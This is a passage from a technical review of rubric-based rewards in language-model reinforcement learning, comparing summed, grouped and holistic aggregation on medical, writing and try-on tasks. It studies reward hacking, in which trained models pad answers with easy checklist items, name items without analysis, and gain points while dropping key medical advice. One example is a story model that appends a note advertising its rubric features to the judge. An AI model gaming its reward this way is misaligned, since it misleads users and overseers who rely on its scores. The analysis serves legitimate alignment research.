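| Is factually correct | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Avoids something | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| All presence-based | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
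| All absence-based | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Answers that covered more required content were longer and contained more wrong claims, but the share of their claims that was wrong had almost no relation to coverage. The extra errors therefore seem to come mostly from making more claims rather than less reliable ones. The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect this, because the panel rated answers by their number of errors, from none for the highest rating to five or more for the lowest. An answer nearly three times as long could therefore score lower even if each claim was as reliable as before. Still, the correct claims in a longer answer don't help a patient who acts on a wrong one.

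The style criteria are only weakly linked to length here, so they look more like the constraints than like the required content. This is another reason not to group them with required facts.

These correlations don't establish that required content caused the problems, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Coverage and length both rose during training, and any two things that rise steadily will correlate. Subtracting each question's average doesn't remove this shared trend. Absence-based satisfaction barely changed, so it would have correlated little with length whatever made the answers longer.

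Each combination of subject and judge also had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with a different random seed. More importantly, no run used the same questions with rubrics made mostly of constraints. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest future experiments that change the category weights or add more criteria for faults. They suspect that rubrics list too few faults because merits are easier to list. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the way points are added up can produce the same kind of reversal.

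### When the total rises and a part of it falls

It is unclear why the model broke the prohibitions, since it lost points for doing so. To see how this happens, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) examined the parts of the total score in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps on RubricHub's chat, science and medical questions, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, and then sorted the criteria into broad groups. For chat, these were instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety.

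The total chat score kept rising, but the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2.0, a separate test of chat ability, rose and then fell. Scores for communication style stagnated. Because the groups overlap, Xia and colleagues also calculated the part of each group's score that the preceding groups couldn't predict. By that measure, both communication style and factual reliability declined. The criteria for conciseness, which make up a third of the weight on communication style, fell steadily even without the adjustment. When the researchers traced the decline to individual answers, they found the model listing irrelevant or redundant content to meet more criteria.

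Adding a constraint to a rubric doesn't guarantee that the policy will follow it. With about 26 equally weighted criteria, each is worth roughly 4% of the score. If an extra paragraph satisfies two content criteria and breaks one on conciseness, the score still rises by about 4 points, and GRPO makes the longer answer more likely. When most of a rubric's weight is on content, an answer can often gain more points by adding content than it loses by breaking a constraint.

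Xia and colleagues tried to correct this without rewriting any criteria. Their method compares the answers in a GRPO group separately on each type of criterion, puts the results on a common scale, and averages them equally. A type with one criterion then counts as much as a type with fifteen. Over the last third of training, the average Arena-Hard score was 72.5, against 67.4 with the ordinary total. On HealthBench the gain was smaller (55.7 against 53.8), perhaps because the medical rubrics were already more evenly balanced. Averaging the scores equally without the common scale lowered the Arena-Hard score to 64.8, because types with a wide spread of scores dominated the average.

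The total rubric reward was about the same with rebalancing as without it, so rebalancing didn't work by slowing training down. At the final step, answers had an average length of 4,496 with rebalancing and 5,180 without it. But in both cases, answers grew by almost 40% over the last 200 steps.

A similar trade-off appeared in fiction. In Hou and colleagues' tests on Creative Writing V3, a benchmark of 32 story prompts, ordinary rubric training raised the instruction-following score from 15.95 to 16.66, but it also raised the scores for two faults, meandering (from 6.99 to 8.26) and overwrought prose (from 8.38 to 9.71).

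One of the printed stories shows the trade-off. The task was to describe part of a gladiator's day with sensory detail and some of the politics of the time, but no combat scene. The base model's narrator watches other gladiators fight, while the rubric-trained model's narrator fights a duel himself. The rubric-trained model also adds a note after the ending to point out that the story contains sensory details and political context. The note might help a judge ticking off required elements, but a reader of fiction wouldn't want it.

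### Did the answers become more alike?

Answers can grow longer without becoming more alike, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how similar the answers were. Other researchers have measured diversity during rubric training, but none of the studies below compares inclusion criteria with constraints.

The most direct evidence comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 HealthBench conversations, had it write 16 answers to each test question, and measured how much the answers overlapped in wording and how far apart they were in meaning. Under ordinary rubric training, diversity collapsed quickly, especially in meaning. The theory in the previous section would predict this, since about two thirds of the weight in HealthBench is on required content.

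Zhou and colleagues got a different result from the same rubrics by changing the training method. Early in training, they showed the model some of the criteria as hints, varying how many it saw for each answer in a group, and then withdrew the hints. Diversity rose at first and then declined only gradually. The model also scored 56.4 on HealthBench, against 52.0 with ordinary rubric training. How similar the answers become therefore depends on how the model explores during training as well as on what the rubric rewards.

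Hou and colleagues also used missed criteria as temporary hints during training, and reported a 5.8% gain in diversity over the base model. A judge compared sets of six stories written for the same prompt, looking for differences in structure, voice and imagery, but the plots didn't have to differ. The base model is an imperfect standard of originality, since both it and the model trained with hints titled their gladiator story "The Weight of the Gladius".

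Other studies report entropy, which measures how unpredictable a policy's choices are as it writes. Low entropy usually means less variety, but it doesn't show whether the lost variety was in ideas or only in wording. *RuACT* (2026) reports that entropy fell under all four training methods it compared on medical rubrics. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary rubric training eventually collapsed into low-entropy, template-like answers. They preserved more diversity late in training by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them.

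A loss of entropy could also have causes other than required content. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write fiction using the same criteria for every story, so the criteria must mostly have described general properties rather than the content of a particular story. With a fixed rubric, the trained model had an entropy ratio of 0.73. A ratio of 1 probably means no change from the base model, in which case about a quarter of the entropy was lost. A method that compared stories in pairs and introduced the criteria one at a time kept the ratio at 0.93.

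Required facts would make answers to one question alike, but a general property that appears in thousands of rubrics may give the answers to all of those questions the same format. Yang and colleagues give the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies "well-organized" whatever the question.

Diversity also falls under other kinds of reward. *BODHI* (2026) examined models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The researchers sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 points partway through a solution, then grouped the continuations by meaning. The trained models produced a narrower range of meanings. This was partly desirable because the models had learned to avoid invalid steps, but they also explored fewer valid ones.

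Rubric training as usually practised seems to make answers more alike, but so does reinforcement learning with other rewards. To find out whether required content strengthens this effect, researchers would need to train the same model on the same questions, once with an inclusion rubric and once with a constraint rubric that is equally hard to satisfy, and compare many answers from each.

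## Is the fault in the criteria or in adding up their points?

A model trained to include required content might get worse because the rubric requires the wrong things, or because a weighted sum is a bad way to combine sound criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, attributes the decline mostly to the sum. Its researchers trained models on the medical questions in RubricHub, kept every criterion's wording, and varied only how they converted the verdicts into a reward. Changing the conversion recovered about a third of the quality lost in training.

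### How easy points make up for a missed decision

Under a weighted sum, points gained on one criterion can replace points lost on any other. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. One covers when to seek emergency care, and others cover reminders about fluids and thermometers, which are much easier to write than correct emergency advice. An answer that gets the emergency advice right and meets four other criteria scores 5/10. An answer that gets it wrong but meets seven others, including the reminders, scores 7/10, so training makes the second answer more likely.

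One test user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The model trained on summed criteria replied with 10,890 characters and failed both criteria physicians wrote for the case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the parent from seeking care.

The researchers also looked for this incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed, in points out of 100. Naming a concrete checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and adding a needless, high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Both effects are too small to distinguish from noise, since a paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by 1.1. If the effects add up, an answer could drop its most important advice, name one more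 item, and still gain about 6 points.

### Criteria that must hold together

The proposed remedy, called ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, ordering tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the answer complies with every criterion in it. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $W_k$ be the total size of the weights in group $k$. Then

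$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

If the policy complies with each criterion independently, with probability $p_i$, the gain in expected score from raising $p_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l}\prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

A criterion therefore adds to the score in proportion to how likely the policy is to meet the rest of its group. With twelve equally weighted criteria in three groups of four, going from never meeting a criterion to always meeting it adds 1/12, or 0.083, under a plain sum. Under grouping, it adds 0.042 if the policy meets each of the other three criteria in the group half the time, and 0.243 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Grouping removes most of the value of meeting isolated criteria and greatly increases the value of meeting the last one missing from a nearly complete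 group.

Grouping criteria can't penalize faults that no criterion mentions, so each ProRubric group ends with a failure clause. This sentence names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the whole group however good the rest of the answer is. In a sum, extra material can outweigh a deduction. The group scores are still added together, so points from one group can offset a failure in another.

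When the researchers grouped the original criteria without rewording them, naming an item no longer raised the score on the same 300 cases (−0.3). Under the full ProRubric reward, naming an item still added 2.2 points, but the needless test now lowered the score by 5.8.

Deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 0.8 points with the criteria grouped word for word and by 2.2 with ProRubric. These drops are surprisingly small if grouping is meant to keep answers that miss a decision from scoring well. The likely reason is that the untrained model already failed most groups, so those groups had no points left to lose. Grouping seems to have worked mainly by no longer rewarding easy additions, and much less by penalizing the important omission.

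### What changing the aggregation recovered

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, for 300 steps with GRPO, usually without a KL penalty. Each figure below is the average of three training runs. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, the kind of score developers usually report. Appropriateness is the score on the HealthBench Consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62, slightly below the average physician's 0.65.

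| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
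| Weighted sum, reweighted criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL coefficient 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL coefficient 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL coefficient 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Training on the sum of the criteria's points raised coverage by 5.5 points and more than halved appropriateness. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. Judges who saw no rubric also preferred the base model's medical answers, as in the earlier experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues.

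Both methods that scored the unchanged criteria without adding up points improved appropriateness and coverage. The same pattern held for the 8B model, with appropriateness at 29.5 with the sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with one overall score. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another model family, gave much lower scores but ranked the 4B models similarly. It scored word-for-word grouping slightly higher than ProRubric (22.4 against 20.3), so the rewritten criteria may add little in medicine.

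Failure clauses helped only a little, if at all. Removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, about as much as ProRubric's own runs differed from one another. The test may understate their value because it deleted only sentences that explicitly mentioned failure. Giving partial credit for each group made almost no difference (36.3), so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem essential.

The other controls make several simpler explanations less likely. Halving the length limit shortened answers by 42% and left appropriateness about the same, though they were still more than twice as long as the base model's. Reweighting tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed duplicates and formatting items, and deducted points for needless tests, but it didn't help. The large KL penalty helped only by almost stopping training. At the smaller coefficient of 0.01, the two rewards gave very different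 results, and ProRubric kept most of the base model's appropriateness while gaining 3.9 points of coverage.

Reweighting is less precise than it looks, partly because a criterion's influence doesn't depend only on its weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a graded score instead of a yes or no. With these judges, influence also depends on the gap between the average scores for answers that meet the criterion and answers that don't. If a judge's scores separate answers more sharply on whether they name a drug than on whether they include a chain of reasoning, the drug will have more influence, even at equal weights. But when Mistral-7B was the judge, equalising the gaps reduced the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because it magnified noise in the criteria with small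 gaps.

### How much of the fault is in the criteria?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* says in its abstract that "the medical criteria are not to blame." Its experiments support a weaker claim. Changing how the scores are combined clearly helps when the criteria stay fixed, so adding them up is part of the problem. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged every 4B medical model trained on a rubric reward to be less appropriate than the base model, and grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered only 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost.

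Adding one fixed item to every checklist, while keeping the ordinary sum, recovered almost as much. The item required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, which makes it a required property in this report's terms. Appropriateness under the sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, and coverage also rose slightly. The same item raised appropriateness to 43.1 under ProRubric and to 44.1 under the single overall score, so better criteria and better aggregation each helped even when the other was already in place.

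The researchers leave this item out of their method because it rewards nearly what the physicians' criteria check, which makes the test easier to pass. That is a fair reason to discount the size of the gain, but the gain is still direct evidence that the checklists lacked something important and that a model can learn it from a summed reward. The item also carried far more weight than an ordinary criterion, as much as an average ProRubric group. The judge that scored it was unreliable too, since a second model found about half of its failing verdicts on the base model's answers unwarranted.

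The results for the other subjects are evidence against blaming the sum alone. The researchers trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing, then scored the models for all four subjects on the same four general properties, such as whether an answer puts the main request first and avoids repetition. The table shows how those scores changed from the base model, and how much two edits changed the summed reward before training.

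| Subject | Change with a sum | Change with ProRubric | Pay for naming an item | Pay for unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

All four models trained on summed points, yet the writing model improved. The fall was largest in medicine, where a bare mention gained the most points. The researchers attribute this to criteria that an answer can satisfy by mentioning something, which is a matter of how the criteria are written. An aggregation rule can make mentions count for less, but they gained points in the first place because the criteria accepted them.

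In science, criteria that demand substance aren't enough either. They require work such as deriving an energy threshold, and naming an item without analysis left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 attempts. The trained model earned its points through real elaboration that the user hadn't asked for, and its answers became less focused. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording, scoring them as a whole, and rewriting them one at a time each recovered at most 3.2 points. Grouping and rewriting them together, as ProRubric does, recovered 7.5 points.

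Nobody yet knows how much of the difference between subjects is due to the form of the rubrics. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while the others have 27 to 32 positive ones, but the tasks differ too. The improvement in writing is also unexplained, since the writing rubric rewarded extra substance almost as much as the medical one did. Perhaps users more often want a longer response when they ask for a story or essay.

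The fault may also lie in a third place, the judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for "vacuous credit", points that an answer keeps after an edit removes the evidence a criterion requires. If a judge grants such points, neither better criteria nor a better formula will fully correct the reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on physician criteria in 27.5% of cases before training and about 45% afterwards. Grouping criteria changes the judging as well as the arithmetic, because the judge reads each group and returns one verdict. Some of the improvement from grouping might come from reading related criteria together.

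Evidence from evaluation without training also points towards the criteria. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of weighting a rubric's criteria while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed. Accuracy at choosing the better of two answers stayed between 71.3% and 73.3%, and they conclude that a rubric's value depends more on how its criteria are designed than on how they are weighted. But all four methods were weighted averages, and none required criteria to be met jointly. The answers also came from models that hadn't trained against the rubric. A flaw in a formula may hardly affect the ranking of ordinary answers but still do great harm after a policy has trained for hundreds of steps and found answers that exploit it.

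### One overall score instead of a sum

Gunjal and colleagues tried both the weighted sum, which they call explicit aggregation, and the single overall rating, which they call implicit aggregation. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall, and they warn that fixed sums can be brittle. They also found little benefit from the weights. A model trained without the importance labels scored 38.8% on their HealthBench sample, against 37.2% with them. Training on the essential criteria alone lowered the score to 34.9%, so dropping the minor items isn't a good way to stop them from compensating for the major ones.

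The clearest comparison since then comes from the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, whose developers trained the same medical model with each method for 200 steps.

| HealthBench score | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, unadjusted | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| Professional, unadjusted | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |

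Adding up the points gives higher scores than implicit aggregation on both benchmarks before the length adjustment but lower scores after it, and the adjusted score on HealthBench Hard is close to zero. The model trained with summed points wrote answers about twice as long as those of the model trained with implicit aggregation, and met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, against 72.9%. The developers suggest that a judge giving one rating stops raising it when further items no longer change the overall impression, while a sum keeps rising with every item. They chose implicit aggregation for their model.

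A single rating gives less information about what to improve. Motwani and colleagues analyse a judge who compares two answers on a whole rubric at once. If the rubric has $K$ equally weighted criteria, they estimate that the information the verdict gives about any one of them shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. With 20 criteria, that is 1/400 of what a comparison on that criterion alone would give. The analysis is informal, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a related problem when it merged each checklist into one pass-or-fail group. Appropriateness was as high as with several groups (36.9), but coverage was lower. In about two thirds of GRPO groups, every answer also received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from them. A rating from 1 to 10 should produce fewer ties than pass or fail.

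### Prerequisites and essential items

A less drastic change is to withhold credit only where one criterion depends on another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of credit for using evidence, which should shrink if the facts themselves are wrong. Adding up the points still awards that credit in full, an error the paper calls false credit propagation. Penalties can be misapplied in the same way, as when an answer that gives no clinical advice loses points for lacking a medical disclaimer.

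Their system, GEAR, has a language model mark which criteria depend on which before training. If the judge thinks a criterion is met with probability $p$ and its prerequisite with probability $q$, GEAR replaces $p$ with

$$p\,\bigl(q + (1-q)\lambda\bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without the other. With $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.3$ and a strong prerequisite, the criterion counts for about 0.40. A plain sum would count it as 0.9, and a hard gate, which treats the prerequisite as simply failed, would count it as 0.

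After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored lower on a 500-question HealthBench set with the hard gate (54.6) than with the plain sum (56.7) or GEAR (62.9). Judging errors probably explain much of the hard gate's lower score. If a judge is right 90% of the time on each of four criteria, with independent errors, it judges all four correctly 66% of the time, and wrongly failing one criterion can cancel credit for everything that depends on it. In a human-labelled sample, the hard gate kept 23% of the credit that answers deserved, while GEAR kept 65%.

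Lv and colleagues also tried writing each prerequisite into the criterion that depended on it while keeping a plain sum. The average score over three benchmarks and two models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Rewording the criteria therefore achieved more than half of GEAR's gain without changing how the points were added up.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* has the strictest version of a gate. It labels some criteria essential and sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one of them or only partly meets two. The reason given is again that good work on additional criteria could otherwise offset a critical failure. Models trained this way scored on average 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 visual benchmarks than models rewarded only for correct final answers. But the method also changed several other things, and no experiment removed the gate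 alone. Most of the method's criteria have a checkable value, such as a time or a position in an image, so an answer better than the reference would rarely fail them.

### What a gate does to a better answer

Grouping criteria doesn't change which answers get full marks. If the criteria and verdicts stay the same, an answer that meets every criterion scores 1 under a sum and under any grouping, and every other answer scores less. A policy that fully maximised either reward would therefore write answers from the same set. If the warehouse is on the delivery checklist, an answer still needs to include a warehouse to get full marks. Grouping does change how much an answer loses when it falls short, and it can increase the loss for an answer that leaves something out for a good reason.

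The delivery rubric could put the warehouse, driver shifts and tracking software in one group worth 7 of the 8 points, or it could make the warehouse alone essential.

| Answer | Sum | Grouped | Warehouse essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's plan | 8/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| The other three measures, with sound reasons against a warehouse | 5/8 | 1/8 | 0/8 |
| The supplier plan | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0/8 |
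| A blank page | 0/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 |

The answer that corrects the author's one mistake keeps most of its points under the sum but almost none under the grouping. If the warehouse criterion is essential, that answer scores no better than a blank page. Likewise, if the 150 mEq dose were essential, an answer to the bicarbonate question that gave good reasons for a different dose would lose all its points instead of 5 out of 22.

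ProRubric's own groups contain gates of this kind. In one printed example, about a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria become four groups worth 233 points. The group on recognising an emergency, worth 59 points, fails if the answer omits advice not to eat or drink. An answer that sends the patient straight to hospital but omits that advice gets the same credit for this group as one that tells the patient to stay at home. The group on tests, worth 36 points, fails if the answer doesn't mention CT scans of both regions, so a doctor with a good reason to scan only one would lose all 36. These failure clauses are inclusion criteria because they forbid omissions.

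ProRubric scored lower than adding up the points on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions where breadth is the aim. It scored 61.1 against 62.9, because its answers summarised the main methods and sometimes left out rarer ones.

A gate on a sound constraint has none of these drawbacks. If "the plan follows from the data supplied" becomes essential in the delivery example's constraint rubric, the supplier plan still scores 8/8, while the bare list and the blank page fall from 4/8 to zero. Several recent systems gate only on faults. In *CARE* (2026), only criteria written to block known reward exploits can set the reward to zero. *V-Rubrics* gives partial credit for positive criteria and cancels it when the judge confirms a listed pitfall.

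*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a veto that removes any positive reward from an image with a known fault but adds nothing for avoiding the fault. A poor image therefore can't gain reward just by avoiding faults, as it could if a sum gave points for each fault avoided. But a veto is appropriate only if the fault is real. If a criterion mistakenly banned changing suppliers, the supplier plan would lose 3 points in a sum and all its points under a veto.

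When good answers can take different routes, a gate would need to accept any one of them, like the separate scoring paths that *SoK* proposes for legal answers. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that GEAR can't represent these alternatives. It also can't supply a criterion that the rubric's author left out.

Of the methods here, only implicit aggregation could give a high score to an answer with a missing item without anyone listing the alternative first. A judge who reads the whole rubric and the supplier plan could decide that the plan is excellent despite having no warehouse, and rate it 9 out of 10. The judge could also treat the rubric as a checklist and rate the plan 2. The outcome depends on the judge's instructions and ability, and none of these experiments tested implicit aggregation on answers known to be better than the author's.

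## How well do rubrics that look only for errors work?

If requiring particular content lowers the scores of better answers, one remedy is to stop requiring it and deduct points only for errors. Researchers disagree about whether a rubric's author can predict those errors. Ikezogwo and colleagues hold that there are usually fewer ways to be wrong than to be right, and that errors fall into more regular patterns. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that an author can list the facts and disclaimers an answer should contain, but can hardly list all the ways it could be misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false.

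### Which is easier to list, merits or errors?

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Ikezogwo and colleagues compare errors with all the valid answers to a task, while Mahmoud and colleagues compare them with the merits one author has in mind. The list of merits is short only because the author has already settled on an answer. For example, the measures in the author's delivery plan fit in four lines, but nobody could list every good delivery plan.

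The two groups also mean different things by listing errors. Ikezogwo and colleagues name a few kinds of error and leave the judge to find the instances. Mahmoud and colleagues mean separate criteria, each written in advance for a particular fault. They don't conclude that rubrics should ignore faults, since they also want to test rubrics with more criteria for faults.

Ikezogwo and colleagues expect error counting to suit tasks that meet three conditions: many outputs are valid, an output is good if it has no errors, and a judge can find the errors by inspection. Their test case is virtual try-on, where a model edits a photo so that the person appears to wear a garment from another picture. The two pictures determine most of what counts as an error, since the person must match the original photo and the garment must match the other picture. A judge can similarly check a translation or a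 summary against the original document.

With a medical question, the judge usually has nothing comparable to check the answer against. A false statement could be about almost anything, and the judge has to know that it is false. Advice often fails the second condition too. For example, the author's delivery plan has no errors, but the supplier plan is better. Ikezogwo and colleagues are probably right about tasks where the input determines what is wrong, and Mahmoud and colleagues are probably right about answers that make open-ended claims about the world.

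### Counting errors in try-on images

The method, called Implicit Error Counting (IEC), turns errors into a reward in five steps:

1. The judge, GPT-5-mini, receives the photo of the person, the picture of the garment and one edited image.
2. It looks for five kinds of error: a badly placed or wrongly shaped garment, the wrong colour or pattern, unrealistic fabric or edges, inconsistent lighting, and unwanted changes to the person or background.
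3. It counts the errors and weighs their severity without reporting the count, then scores each kind from 0 to 1. A catastrophic error, such as the wrong type of garment, pushes the score towards zero.
4. The average of the five scores becomes the image's reward, $R$.
5. A calibration step puts the rewards in each GRPO group on a common scale.

With $m$ as the group's median reward and $d$ as the median distance from it, the calibrated reward is approximately

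$$R' = 0.05 + \frac{0.95}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{R-m}{1.4826\,d}$$

If the median is 0.80 and $d$ is 0.05, an image scoring 0.90 gets about 0.80 after calibration, and an image at the median gets 0.525. The order of the images stays the same.

A missing sleeve counts as an error, so the judge does require some content. But the picture of the garment determines that content, not the author's idea of a good answer.

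Ikezogwo and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter image model for 60 steps with each of several rewards. In direct scoring, the judge gave one overall score. For the rubric reward, a model wrote 18 to 30 criteria for each pair of pictures, without an ideal result to work from. In the main test, GPT-5 counted the errors in the finished images, with major errors counting for more, so lower scores are better. The test used 350 pairs with the garment laid flat and 350 with someone else wearing it.

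| Training reward | Garment laid flat | Garment worn |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| Direct overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Explicit error lists | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| IEC | 5.31 | 5.20 |

IEC did best in both settings, but its lead over direct scoring was small compared with the spread in scores, which was about 1.7 on flat garments. Direct scoring also beat the rubrics, and on flat garments its lead over them was almost four fifths as large as IEC's. Most of IEC's lead over the rubrics may therefore come from dropping the checklist rather than from counting errors.

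The published averages are also doubtful, because they are all very close to the results for dresses, which make up only 149 of the 350 pairs. If each garment type is weighted by its number of pairs, IEC still leads on flat garments (5.02, against 5.20 for direct scoring and 5.38 for rubrics), but direct scoring leads on worn garments (5.32, against 5.47 for IEC and 5.62 for rubrics). When Ikezogwo and colleagues repeated the worn-garment test with a judge from another model family, IEC led on the published averages, but the same reweighting puts rubrics narrowly ahead of it (5.61 against 5.71).

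The main metric also counts errors, which could favour a model trained to avoid them. That can't fully explain the IEC model's advantage, because on flat garments it also got a higher rubric score (0.875) than the model trained on rubrics (0.826). There is little evidence from human judges. Annotators ranked eight images for each of 25 samples, and their favourite was also the error-counting metric's top image 60% of the time, compared with 30% for both direct scoring and rubrics. All those images came from the starting model, so the study tested the metric, not IEC as a training reward.

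The experiment also doesn't compare prohibitions with required content, because the rubrics themselves contained many prohibitions. The instructions for writing them required 8 to 12 items on general faults, worded "Avoids X". In one printed example, 19 of the 37 criteria were general checks for faults such as blurring and duplicated limbs, and every image passed all 19. The few criteria about the garment itself had little influence on the score. If anything, the experiment is evidence for letting a judge look for whatever is wrong rather than giving it a fixed list of faults.

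### Why explicit error lists failed as a reward

Training the model with a reward calculated from written lists of errors made it slightly worse on flat garments and clearly worse on garments being worn, though such a reward seems more transparent than one based on a hidden count.

The judge's error lists were too inconsistent. In one group, all eight images were attempts at the same long-sleeved dress, and the judge listed anywhere from 0 to 17 errors. An image without long sleeves got a perfect score because the judge listed no errors. Another image had the sleeves but scored 0.874 because the judge listed a flattened skirt and a visible seam. GRPO compares images within a group, so it rewarded the model for omitting the sleeves. Calibration couldn't fix this because it preserves the order of the scores.

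At the point in training where IEC's rewards peaked, explicit counting found no errors in 24.5% of images and as many as 26 in others. IEC's judge also briefly listed errors alongside its scores. It always listed at least one, with a median of five and a maximum of ten. Asking for a score seems to make the judge's assessment depend less on which errors it happens to write down.

Inconsistent lists are less harmful if the judge can revise them. For the main metric, GPT-5 pools the errors it finds across several images and then checks every image against the pool. If it finds a missing sleeve in one image, it checks the others for the same fault. Ikezogwo and colleagues used this procedure only for evaluation.

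### A benchmark built around predicted mistakes

Text benchmarks can also start from errors. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) presents 223 professional tasks whose obvious reading leads to the wrong analysis. In one, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) has published accusations against a company. The short seller has already prepared replies to a point-by-point rebuttal, which is the tempting response.

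Each rubric has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" and five "ideal". If $\bar g$ and $\bar i$ are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that an answer meets, then

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any mandatory criterion fails} \\ 0.40 + 0.35\,\bar g + 0.25\,\bar i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer that meets every mandatory criterion, three good-to-have criteria and one ideal criterion scores 0.66. If it fails one mandatory criterion, it scores zero.

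In April 2026, the best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks. Where it scored zero, it met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria, so simply adding up the points would have given many of those answers respectable scores. Maloo counts each model's best run of three. There are no human results for comparison, so the low pass rate could partly reflect criteria that good professionals would also fail.

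Maloo's claim that the rubrics test for pitfalls instead of correct answers is only partly true. Of the 1,131 mandatory criteria, 28% test whether the answer avoids or rejects a predicted mistake, and 15% require it to explain a mechanism, such as why a plan would fail. About 74% of tasks have at least one mandatory criterion about avoiding a specific wrong answer.

The blank-page test shows how much content the rest demand. Maloo summarises the mandatory criteria for ten example tasks, 50 in all, and a blank page would pass only two of them. One is to avoid recommending a point-by-point rebuttal to the short seller, and the other is to avoid setting the sales team against the support team. Nearly all the others require a named insight or action:

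- The company facing the short seller must propose a financial show of strength, such as buying back its own shares.
- A chief executive choosing between layoffs and a 40% pay cut must choose layoffs, and explain that the best employees would leave after a pay cut.
- A founder choosing between two board candidates must reject both and look for a third.

These are inclusion criteria, and the gate makes them stricter than usual. A finance director who thought the company couldn't spare the cash and found another way to restore confidence could score zero. Maloo's guidelines warn against rubrics that encode one right answer, but these examples come close to doing so.

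Another task asks for the goals of a performance improvement plan for a disruptive engineer who once sued a former employer. All 16 models scored zero. Many of their goals were poor because they were subjective or depended on colleagues' cooperation. But one mandatory criterion requires the response to acknowledge the risk of a lawsuit. A response containing only excellent goals would fail it, although a manager would have good reason not to mention that risk in a document the engineer will read.

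Still, it makes sense to require an insight, because an answer that never mentions the trap may have avoided it deliberately or just by saying very little.

### Models that learn not to answer

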